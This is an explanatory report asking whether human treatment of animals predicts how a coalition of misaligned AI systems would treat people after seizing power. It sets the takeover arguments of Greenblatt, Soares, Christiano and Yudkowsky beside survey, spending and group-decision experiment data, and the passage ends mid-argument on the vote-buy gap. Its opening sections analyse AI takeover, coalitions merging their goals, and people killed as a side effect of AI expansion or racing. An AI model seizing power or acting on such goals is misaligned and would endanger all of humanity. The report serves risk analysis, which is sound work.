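# What Human Treatment of Other Species Predicts for People Under Powerful AI Systems

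## The question and the comparison behind it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use people's treatment of animals to predict how powerful AI systems would treat people. Humans hold nearly all the power over other species. Most people care about those species a little, but few would give up much for them. Under these conditions, governments protect some species and set land aside for them, while habitat loss continues elsewhere and factory farms raise billions of animals. If AI systems gained the same kind of power over people and cared about them just as little, the treatment of animals would be one of the few precedents for how people might fare.

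The forecast assumes that several AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions already hold power together, and that some or all of them care slightly about people. The question is whether people would then survive, and in what conditions they would live. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a system with a very weak wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans while keeping them in a shelter, or might scan their brains and run them as software. Leaving the Earth intact would take more resources, though he guesses still less than a billionth of what the system could eventually reach. How likely a takeover is and how to prevent one are separate questions.

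### What the forecast supposes

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intended. The conflict can be mild, but Greenblatt's forecast concerns systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of people controls. He uses "takeover" to mean that such systems seize effectively all power, rather than simply buying it from people in deals that they go on to honour. A misaligned system need not be hostile, since its goals may have nothing to do with people and still give it a use for the land, energy and matter on which people depend.

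An AI coalition is several AI systems that together hold nearly all power and act on terms agreed among themselves. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes something close to one. Two misaligned systems threaten war, and a third, which serves the United States and its allies, decides that a settlement is better. The three divide outer space, with half going to one misaligned system and a quarter to each of the others, and then design a fourth AI to enforce the bargain. People keep the Earth because one party to the talks represents them and the other two have little interest in it. If every member of a coalition were misaligned, none would represent people, who would have to rely on whatever slight concern the members happened to have for them.

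Such a coalition might act on a compromise utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A compromise utility function is a single joint goal built from the members' separate goals, each given a weight. In its simplest form, with the members' utilities on a common scale, it is a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

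The idea goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list message by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Trade brings the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to keep everyone in the firm working for the owners. Two AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to carry out their joint purpose.

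In a coalition's joint goal, each member's goal is weighted by its power. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay by Brian Tomasik for the Center on Long-Term Risk, acknowledges as an unwelcome fact that the parties with more power in a bargain get more of what they want. People under an AI coalition would have almost no power, so they would have almost no weight of their own. Their interests could enter the joint goal only through a member whose own goal already included them. If one of three equally powerful systems cared about people, its concern would count in the joint goal at a third of its original strength.

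Slight concern is a real preference for another being's good that its holder gives up when acting on it would take more than a small sacrifice. Someone who would pay a few dollars to save a species of frog, but would not move house for it, has slight concern for the frog. In this report, an AI system "cares" about people if its goals give their good some weight, whether or not it has feelings.

The phrase is ambiguous, as the comments on Greenblatt's notes showed. One commenter wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not spend one per cent of his fruit budget on apples; he just buys peaches. Similarly, an AI system might like the idea of a preserved Earth but always prefer some other use of the resources. Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas he meant caring enough to accept a small loss in the decisions the system really faces.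 The commenter doubted that advanced AI systems would care in that way, and the doubt is reasonable. But the forecast depends on Greenblatt's meaning, because people would gain nothing from an AI system that liked them but always chose something else.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison with animals began as a warning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that people control the world because of their intelligence, and that if they build more intelligent systems that do not want to obey them, humans may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had called the same worry the "gorilla problem". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) with a two-line version of the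 argument, which says that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He adds that the logic is very far from airtight, and that picturing two species in conflict leaves out much of what a meeting between them could involve.

This argument is about power. It does not settle what the stronger party would do with it, which depends on what that party wants.

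Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argued that a completely indifferent AI would kill people because it could use the energy in sunlight and living matter, and because people left alone might build a rival to it. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said people would die as a side effect. His post considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replied that people keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that horse numbers fell steeply once cars arrived. The remaining horses are there because some people like horses. He granted that an AI that cared about people in that way would spare them, but he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as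 it grew more capable, was almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Soares's post that the tiny bit was the crux. Sparing people would take so small a share of a powerful AI's resources (he guessed a billionth or less) that even a faint preference for or against their survival would matter more than the gain from killing them. Human societies, he wrote, devote a far larger share to preserving the environment and to other aims they hold only weakly. He still thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, mainly through conflict. An AI system with rivals could lose its share of everything by waiting a few days, even though the same delay would make almost no difference to a civilisation.

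Soares conceded some of this. He said he had meant only to show what follows from utter indifference, and he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he doubted that actual humans would benefit.

His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), disputed the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. The example counts against the view that the small sacrifice is enough to protect people. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's argument, which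 also assumes that the AI has some wish to spare them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered the comparison with conservation in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main reply, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, is that the urge to preserve nature is peculiar to humans and AI systems are unlikely to share it. They add that the human urge would be a poor model even if an AI acquired it. People rally to save pandas but let the giant earwig die out, and an AI with equally mixed motives might preserve people only after altering them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* rejects the assumption that an AI with some humanlike values would give some weight, however low, to human values as a whole. An AI might have a strange version of curiosity or conservationism, and its admirers might call it partly aligned, even if human flourishing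 were no part of its goal.

The pandas and earwigs are evidence from the record of how humans have treated other species. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hopeful reading of that record, but they also use it to argue about what weak and selective concern would produce, so its details matter to both sides.

### The inference and the evidence for it

Written out in full, the inference from animals to people runs as follows.

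1. People care slightly about other species. Surveys of what people would pay, along with their donations and purchases, measure how strong this concern is.
2. Group decisions turned that concern into certain outcomes. The evidence is historical: what laws, markets and votes did for wild and farmed animals, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
3. AI systems may care slightly about people. Only work on AI systems can test this, by experiment on how training shapes their goals and by argument about what becomes of those goals as the systems grow more capable.
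4. The joint decisions of AI systems may resemble human group decisions. Bargaining theory bears on this, and so does any evidence on how well AI systems can make agreements with one another and enforce them.
5. People may therefore expect outcomes similar to those that animals have had. This conclusion has no evidence of its own. It carries over every doubt about the earlier steps, and it also needs a decision about which animals to compare people with, since a giant panda and a broiler chicken have fared very differently.

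The prediction for people depends on where the chain breaks. If AI systems do not care about people, Soares's argument about indifference applies and conservation history is irrelevant. If they do care but make decisions in some unhuman way, people could fare better or worse than animals have. A coalition of systems that could bargain easily and enforce its bargains might act on small concerns that tend to get lost in human politics. Rival systems that could not agree might override a concern they all shared, because each would fear falling behind. Greenblatt lists this kind of industrial race among the ways a small motivation to spare people could fail.

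Readers of Soares's post disagreed about which of these is more likely. One said coordination is hard for anyone and saw no reason why AI systems should find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. Another pointed to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still subjugated the peoples they met. The colonial example counts against the idea that divisions among AI systems would protect people, but it is another case of humans dealing with humans, so it may not carry over to AI systems.

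Humanity is the only dominant intelligent species that anyone can study. The record covers thousands of species and many laws, which makes it possible to compare policies. But humans made all of those decisions with the same evolved psychology, so even this many observations show little about how minds in general behave. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the readiness to care a little about almost anything is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and a tribal past. Christiano held in 2023 that nobody could point to an intelligent system that reliably would not care. The human case proves that a powerful species can care slightly about weaker ones, but it cannot settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how common such concern would be among other kinds of mind.

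The human record also contains no direct evidence on whether AI systems will care about people. That limit is easiest to see if the forecast is split in two:

P(people do well) = P(AI cares) × P(people do well | AI cares) + P(AI does not care) × P(people do well | AI does not care)

The vertical bar means "given that". What happened to animals can inform the second factor, the chance that people do well given that AI systems care slightly, but it offers almost no evidence about the first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, as one of its central points, that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. For anyone who agrees with them, the history of conservation can change the forecast very little. Greenblatt thinks it substantially more likely than not that AI systems would have some small motivation to keep people alive, although he counts rewards from other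 powerful beings as well as care. The more of that probability a forecaster assigns to care itself, the more the forecast depends on what slight human concern has done for animals.

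## Measuring how much people care about other species

A forecast that assumes slight concern requires a rough estimate of how slight it is. Someone who would give up a tenth of her income for other species and someone who would give up a millionth both care a little, but they would treat the animals in their power very differently. Christiano's argument depends on such an estimate, since he holds that humanity devotes more than a millionth of its resources to weaker beings. Researchers have tried to estimate people's concern for other species using surveys about money, hypothetical choices between human and animal lives, and records of spending.

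### What people say they would pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an outcome. Economists can infer it from real purchases, but the survival of a species isn't sold, so they usually ask people instead. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents read about a species and a plan to protect it. They then name the most they would pay for the plan, or say whether they would pay a set amount. Their answers can mix several motives. Economists separate use value, which comes from things like hunting or watching animals, from nonuse value, which a person can hold without ever seeing the animal. Nonuse value includes the wish to leave a species to one's grandchildren, which is concern for the grandchildren.

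*The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) pooled 109 estimates of willingness to pay for threatened species from 47 studies in 19 countries. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *A review of non-market valuation studies of threatened species and ecological communities*, an Australian survey of 76 papers, found that in many cases the amounts people say they would pay far exceed the cost of protecting or recovering the species. Pannell (2022) quotes a similar result for Australia as a whole, in which people said they would pay many times what it would cost to conserve every threatened species in the country.

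The study he quotes adds that people are unlikely to pay such sums in real life. Part of the gap may come from politics, because no household can save a species alone and people often vote for things they would not buy. But part of it comes from flaws in the surveys. Pannell (2019), one of Subroy's co-authors, complained in a blog post about their paper that many surveys asked about "protecting" a species without telling respondents what threatened it or how safe it would become. The team had to leave out many studies because of this and other weaknesses.

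The best-known evidence against these surveys came out of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected the government to base a damage claim on a contingent valuation survey, and it hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), recruiters stopped shoppers in two Georgia malls and asked what they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil ponds. The questionnaire had three versions, which put the number of birds saved at 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and about 400 people answered each.

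The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 each time. The mean was a tenth higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The implied price per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. The researchers had discarded 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or rejected the exercise. The remaining answers varied so widely that the survey could have failed to detect a rise of about $30, but it would have detected one anywhere near proportional to the number of birds.

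Exxon had an interest in this result, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company did not influence which topics the team chose or how it studied them. Critics of the method then claimed that few tests on separate groups of respondents existed apart from those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The economist Richard Carson answered in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30. The argument has since moved to how large a difference in offers is large enough, which *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) discusses. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reports a survey that asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and its baseline analysis gave an ambiguous result. The bird survey therefore proves that offers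 can be almost flat, but not that they always are.

Flat offers might also be reasonable. A commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that people offer what they see as their fair share of a joint effort. A fair share of the cost of some nets need not depend on how many birds they save. The commenter also pointed out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000. This fits less well, because a limited budget does not explain why the median offer stayed at $25 when most of the shoppers could have afforded more.

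On either account, people seem to have been paying to support a cause more than to save a particular number of birds. This matters if AI systems turn out to care about people in a similar way. A system that would give up about as much to keep a million people alive as to keep eight billion alive might settle for keeping only a million alive.

Even a survey that passed every test of this kind would not show whether people would actually pay. Boyle describes two early comparisons of survey answers with cash sales. Hunters' answers about deer permits were off by 25 and 33 per cent in two experiments and accurate in a third, and shoppers' answers about strawberries matched what they paid. But hunters know what a permit is worth to them, and almost everyone has bought strawberries. Because hardly anyone has paid for a species to survive, these results give little assurance that surveys about other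 species are accurate.

### Human lives against animal lives

Psychologists have also measured concern for animals without using money, by asking people whom they would save. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) asked 222 American adults and 207 children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats they would save. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred.

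When choosing between one person and one dog, 85 per cent of the adults saved the person and 8 per cent saved the dog. When choosing between one person and a hundred dogs, 61 per cent still saved the person. The paper's abstract describes this as "almost all" adults, which is too strong for dogs. Among the children, 71 per cent saved the hundred dogs. With one of each, 35 per cent of the children saved the person, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Both groups cared less about pigs than about dogs.

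Adults and children gave similar ratings for how clever the three species are and how much they can suffer, so different beliefs about animal minds cannot explain most of the gap. Wilks et al. suspect that people learn the strong preference for humans from the society around them, probably in adolescence. If so, the weight that adults give to animals comes partly from living in cultures that eat them and is not a constant of human nature.

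Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, tested whether people favour humans because humans have more capable minds, and found that mental capacity influenced people's choices less than species did. They asked 250 Americans who should get a life-saving medicine: a human with impaired mental capacities or a chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, 66 per cent still chose the human and 14 per cent the chimpanzee. In a second study, the hypothetical chimpanzees had abilities at or above the normal human level. Across the cases where the chimpanzee was more capable, 53 per cent on average chose the human and 29 per cent the chimpanzee.

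In later studies in the same series, many participants also judged that members of any species should put their own kind first. An AI system that learned this rule from people would favour other AI systems, and pointing to human intelligence would be a weak argument against it.

People also reason differently about harming animals than about harming humans. *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports ten studies with 4,662 participants, who found it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save a larger number than to do the same to humans. Participants still had reservations about harming animals, according to *How People Value The Lives Of Animals Relative To Humans*, Faunalytics' summary of research in this area. The Australians in the study that Pannell quotes showed a similar pattern on a real issue. They cared much more about whether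 a species survived than how, and they supported killing feral animals to save it. Slight concern of this sort can protect a species while leaving individual animals expendable. People would have reason to fear the same treatment from an AI system, which could preserve humanity while giving little weight to any particular person.

These dilemmas are good at ranking humans and animals but poor at measuring slight concern. A person who gives a dog a thousandth of the weight of a human would save the human from the sinking boat every time, and so would a person who gives the dog no weight, even though the first would still go to some trouble for the dog on an ordinary day. The chooser also gives up nothing in these dilemmas, whereas the forecast depends on what a powerful agent would give up.

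### What people spend

Spending is better evidence on that point because someone has actually paid. The widest count is in the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), which estimates that governments and private funders put $220 billion, in 2024 dollars, into "nature-based solutions" in 2023. The term covers work to protect, restore or sustainably manage ecosystems. The total was 5 per cent higher than in 2022, and governments supplied $197 billion of it.

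The largest part, $82.2 billion, was domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, which grew by 11 per cent in a year. Another $66.3 billion went to sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $15 billion each went to wastewater management and reducing pollution. Private funders gave $23.4 billion. Their largest item, at about $7 billion, was biodiversity offsets, which compensate for the damage that development projects do elsewhere. Philanthropy came to less than $1 billion.

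The government figures are less precise than they look, because budgets have no line for nature-based solutions. UNEP instead multiplies broader budget lines by fixed shares. It took these shares from the literature and expert review, and it applies the same ones to every country. A spending total does not show which species benefit. It also understates concern for other species to the extent that it leaves out opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use that people give up, such as the crops they do not grow on protected land. A government that bans farming in a forest, for example, may spend almost nothing and still impose a large sacrifice.

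The count excludes farmed-animal charities because they don't work on ecosystems. These charities spend much less than governments spend on conservation, but their donors' motives are easier to infer, because someone who pays for a campaign to get hens out of cages gets no clean water, scenery or tourism in return.

### More than a millionth?

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving existing weaker agents what they want. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. In one of their exchanges, Christiano wrote that humans collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of existing weak agents, but that cows get only a small fraction of this.

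In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he set a much lower bar. Most societies, he wrote, would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources even on treating fictional characters well. He put a trillionth at $100 a year for all of humanity, which implies a world output of $100 trillion. A millionth is then $100 million a year. (World output is now nearer $110 trillion, which would lower the fractions below by about a tenth.) Conservation spending as a share of output is:

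$220 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.0022

That is 0.22 per cent, or 2,200 millionths. On the broadest reading, Christiano's claim is true with a great deal to spare.

But much of the $220 billion is spent to benefit people. UNEP defines nature-based solutions as actions that provide human well-being along with benefits for biodiversity, so spending with no use to humans would hardly qualify. Wastewater projects give people clean water, and sustainable fishing maintains the supply of fish to eat. Counting only domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes lowers the share to 822 millionths. Some of that money also protects water supplies, views and places to visit.

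Government budgets don't record what share of spending is for the animals' own sake, so any figure is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the share assumed.

| Spending counted as concern for other species | Amount per year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| All nature-based solutions | $220 billion | 2,200 |
| Domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes | $82.2 billion | 822 |
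| A tenth of that government spending | $8.2 billion | 82 |
| A hundredth of it | $0.82 billion | 8 |
| Christiano's threshold | $0.1 billion | 1 |

The claim fails only if less than about one dollar in 820 of biodiversity spending is for the animals' own sake. A share that low seems unlikely, because voters and officials who cared only about water and tourism would have little reason to protect obscure species in remote places.

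Soares's objection is harder to answer with spending figures. He doubts that humans are even one-millionth kind in Christiano's sense, because people who care about weaker beings tend to have their own ideas of what would be good for those beings. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Conservation gives his view some support, since a programme that shoots feral cats to save a rare marsupial overrides what the cats want in order to serve a human idea of what nature should contain.

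On this reading, money for species hardly counts, so the claim depends on spending aimed at the welfare of individual animals. Farmed-animal charities alone would meet the threshold if they spent a total of $100 million a year. If they spent an illustrative $300 million, their share would be three millionths. Sanctuaries and rescue centres for other animals would add to this. The claim is therefore probably still true, but spending exceeds the threshold by perhaps a few times instead of a few thousand times.

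Human concern for other species easily meets the lower thresholds on any reading. A billionth of world output is $100,000 a year, which is less than many single animal shelters spend. A billionth was also Christiano's upper guess for the share of its resources a powerful AI would give up by sparing people, so human levels of concern would be more than enough if AI systems had them and acted on them. However, the human fraction is a share of one year's income, whereas his estimate is a share of everything the AI could ever reach. Nobody knows whether people would keep giving the same fraction if they were a billion times richer.

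### Protection against damage

Humanity meets Christiano's threshold and still does other species enormous harm. For the same year, UNEP counts $7.3 trillion of finance for activities that damage nature, about 33 times its total for nature-based solutions. Private lenders and investors supplied $4.9 trillion of this. The other $2.4 trillion was government subsidy, roughly twelve times what governments spent on nature-based solutions. It included $1.13 trillion for fossil fuels and about $0.4 trillion each for farming and water use.

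The $7.3 trillion measures finance rather than the damage it causes. UNEP classes private finance as harmful according to the pressures that each kind of business typically puts on nature, and the total includes electricity companies, makers of health-care equipment and some renewable energy. It also leaves out harm along supply chains, which makes food and farming look less destructive than they are. Subtracting one total from the other would be misleading, because a dollar lent to a power company does not undo a dollar spent on a forest ranger. But the imbalance is so large that even a big classification error would leave far more money on the harmful side.

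Almost none of this money goes to people who want to hurt animals. It pays for power, food and buildings, and the harm is a side effect. Christiano's measure of kindness counts only what an agent spends on helping the weak, so an agent can score well while doing them much greater harm in pursuit of something else. Christiano sees the same danger for people. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he wrote that the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a more plausible threat to human life than an AI enclosing the Sun. A small budget for human welfare would do people little good if the same AI systems let their industry ruin the climate.

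People would need such systems to show restraint, which may require a much smaller sacrifice from an AI than from humans. Humans would have to redirect finance worth about 7 per cent of world output to stop funding activities that harm nature. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something like a month and use a minuscule amount of resources. If he is right, the slight concern that has failed to restrain human industry could be enough to restrain an AI's. If restraint turns out to require a large sacrifice from AI systems too, for example because they are racing one another, the ratio of 33 to 1 is a better guide to what people should expect than the 2,200 millionths.

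## How the way a group decides changes the result

The people who pay to protect other species also pay for much more harm to them. Part of the reason is that almost all of these outcomes depend on many people's choices, combined by a decision rule such as a market in which everyone buys for themselves, a majority vote, a veto or a negotiated deal. Experiments with mice, charities and eggs suggest that the same slight concern can lead to opposite outcomes under different rules.

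### Ten euros or a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people in Bonn could take €10 and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. The animals were "surplus" laboratory mice that would have been gassed anyway, though participants learned this only afterwards. The mice they saved lived on in good conditions.

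In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) used the same choice to study groups. They had 124 people each decide alone about one mouse, and 128 people decide in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member who took the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if even one member took it, all eight mice were killed. Members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices.

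Among the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test. All 16 groups included at least one person who took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

Most of this follows from arithmetic. If half of all people would refuse the money when alone, the chance that eight of them all refuse is:

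(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4 per cent

If 54 per cent of people refuse, as they did when deciding alone, a group of eight still has only a 0.7 per cent chance of saving its mice. Under this rule, almost all the mice would have died even if joining a group had changed nobody's behaviour. The extra takers matter for psychology, but they caused few additional deaths. For a group of eight to have an even chance of saving its mice, about 92 per cent of people would have to refuse.

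Why did more people take the money in groups? Falk and colleagues explain it by the chance of being pivotal. A person is pivotal if her own choice changes the group's outcome, which here meant that all seven other members had refused. Suppose that the death of the mice is as bad for her as losing c times €10, and that she thinks she is pivotal with probability p. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die, and her payoff is 1 − c. If she refuses, they still die with probability 1 − p, and her expected payoff is −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is better when:

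p × c < 1

Someone who would let the mice die only for €50 or more has a c of 5. She refuses the €10 when she decides alone, because her choice determines whether the mice die. In a group, she takes it if she thinks there is less than a 20 per cent chance that everyone else will refuse.

The members' stated beliefs fit this account. Right after choosing, they estimated the chance that all the others had refused the money. About half put it at 10 per cent or less, and a quarter put it above 35 per cent. The lower the estimate, the more likely the person was to have taken the money. In a second experiment, outsiders with nothing at stake gave very similar estimates, which suggests that members were not giving low estimates to excuse themselves.

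Most members greatly overestimated their influence. Since 41.4 per cent of members refused the money, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2 per cent. Falk and colleagues calculate that with accurate beliefs, almost everyone who was weighing consequences would have taken the money. The second experiment, which offered a choice between €10 and a €15 donation for children with cancer, gives this some support. Group members became more selfish when they played again, while people deciding alone did not on average. When members chose one after another, hardly anyone refused after learning that an earlier member had taken the money.

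The people who took the money still cared about mice. Falk and colleagues estimate from the choices and beliefs that the average member would have needed about €71 to accept the death of eight mice, and that only about 9 per cent would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone. These figures depend on an assumed distribution of concern among members, but they illustrate how a group can destroy something that most of its members value far more than what they get for it. By the same estimates, about 14 per cent of members would have refused the money however little difference refusing made. In a group of eight under this rule, their refusal saves no mice unless the other seven refuse too.

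### Whether markets are to blame

Falk and Szech drew a different conclusion from their 2013 experiment, namely that markets erode moral values. In their simplest market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 46.0 per cent of people deciding alone. (The 2019 paper reports the same percentage for the same number of people deciding alone, so the two results probably share a comparison group and are not independent.)

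The market traders had ten rounds, while the people deciding alone had one. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Participants in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in a market and others decided without one, in either one round or ten. The table gives the percentage willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

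| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

Repetition accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the remaining gap between market and no market is not statistically significant. Bartling and colleagues conclude that neither their data nor the original data support the claim about markets. They do not claim that markets never have this effect.

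The effect of repetition comes partly from how people were classified. Bartling and colleagues, like Falk and Szech, used the lowest price each person would accept in any of the ten rounds. When they used each person's median price instead, the shares for ten rounds fell to about 57 per cent with or without a market. Many people held to a high standard in some rounds and a low one in others. The typical round is the better guide when a harm can be repaired, but the worst round may be the one that matters when it can't, as with the extinction of a species.

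In other markets, traders can more easily excuse a harmful trade. An airline passenger, for example, may reason that if she gives up a cheap seat, someone else will take it and the plane will fly anyway. Economists call this the replacement logic. It rarely applied in the early experiments, because each person could trade only once and a refusal usually did prevent a harm. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) built markets with five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could make only one trade. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing it.

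Moral restraint weakened in the first version and vanished in the second. When nobody was pivotal, 83 per cent of participants tried to trade for tiny gains, compared with 16 per cent when each could trade only once. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every market, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. Restraint collapsed just as completely in groups that the researchers had filled with moderately concerned people, which means a few ruthless traders were not responsible.

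People in a market can still act on concern for others if a buyer's choice changes what is produced. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that people behaved only slightly less fairly in their market than in comparable individual decisions. The evidence suggests that fairness depends more on how likely a person's choice is to change the outcome than on whether the choice is made in a market.

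### Voting to do harm

In three experiments with almost 2,000 participants, voting did not make people more selfish. Large votes should have that effect if people excuse themselves whenever their own vote is unlikely to decide the result. In the first experiment, 574 students at Linköping University in Sweden chose between 63 kronor for themselves and a donation of the same amount for measles vaccines. Of those who decided alone, 21.1 per cent kept the money, compared with 21.4 per cent who voted to keep it in groups of 49, where the majority's choice bound everyone.

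The other two experiments used groups of five that could take money from a donation. In one, people chose to take it in 51 per cent of decisions when deciding alone and 44 per cent when their group decided by majority vote. In the other, each member proposed an amount and the group took the middle one. People proposed about as much as they took when deciding alone. People who thought they were unlikely to decide the outcome did not behave worse.

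The way the money is paid may explain the contrast with the mouse groups. A member of a mouse group who chose the €10 was certain to get it, while her effect on the mice was uncertain. Under a majority vote, a voter gets the money only if the group decides to take it, so her vote affects either both her pay and the donation or neither. A small chance of casting the deciding vote therefore reduces her expected gain and the expected harm in the same proportion, which gives her no new reason to be selfish.

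Majority rule can even make a group more generous than its members. Imagine 49 people, a fifth of whom would keep the money rather than give it to a charity. If each decides alone, the charity loses a fifth of the donations. If the majority decides for everyone, the selfish fifth will almost always be outvoted, and the charity will get all the money. Under the rule of the mouse experiment, the charity would get practically nothing.

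A veto can protect the weak because it lets one member with a conscience stop the harm, but people are more likely to vote for the harm when they know that others could stop it. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on taking $1.50 meant for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. When one vote was enough, 67 per cent voted to take the money, compared with 73 per cent under majority rule and 79 per cent when all three had to agree.

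Here, the rule that let one person cause the harm drew the fewest votes for it, which seems to contradict the mouse experiment. But Feess and colleagues split the money among all three members however each had voted, so when one vote was enough, a member could vote no with a clear conscience and still hope to get her 50 cents. To remove this temptation, they looked in another version only at people who knew that their own vote would decide the outcome. The pattern became stronger, with 49, 63 and 78 per cent voting for the harm. When random draws replaced the other members' deciding votes, the effect shrank by about half. People seem to find it easier to do wrong when someone else could have prevented it and did not.

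The increase in votes for the harm was too small to cancel the protection that a veto gives. If members vote independently at the rates in the main version, the chance that a group of three takes the money is:

- one vote is enough: 1 − 0.33³ ≈ 96 per cent
- majority: 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 + 0.73³ ≈ 82 per cent
- all must agree: 0.79³ ≈ 49 per cent

In one experiment with pairs, however, a veto made people more likely to choose the harmful option. *The impact of voting rules and communication in groups* (2018), a draft paper on 186 participants in Germany, compared a rule that let either partner save a donation with one that settled disagreements by the equivalent of a coin toss. With a veto, 78.5 per cent voted to take the money instead, compared with 50.5 per cent without one. Pairs with a veto took the money about two thirds of the time, and the others about half the time. The experiment had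 fewer than 40 people in each condition, so the result is less secure than that of Feess and colleagues. It may also be limited to very small groups. If eight members each voted independently for a harm 79 per cent of the time, they would all agree to it only about 15 per cent of the time.

### People who buy caged eggs and vote to ban them

The same person can act in opposite ways when shopping and when voting. The vote-buy gap is the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who already avoid buying it. Similar gaps appear well beyond animal welfare. In 1976, 64 per cent of Michigan's voters supported compulsory deposits on drink containers, while returnable containers made up less than 15 per cent of beer purchases.

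Such figures compare totals, so the voters and the shoppers might have been different people. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) therefore followed individuals in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Participants chose a real snack from a selection that included some made with eggs from caged hens, then voted on whether to ban those snacks. In the control group, about 80 per cent of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban.

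*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) argues that such people need not be confused or hypocritical. In its model, everyone buys one box of a dozen eggs, either caged at price p₁ or cage-free at the higher price p₂. Each person's level of concern, λ, is the amount she would pay to have one fewer box come from caged hens, no matter who buys that box.

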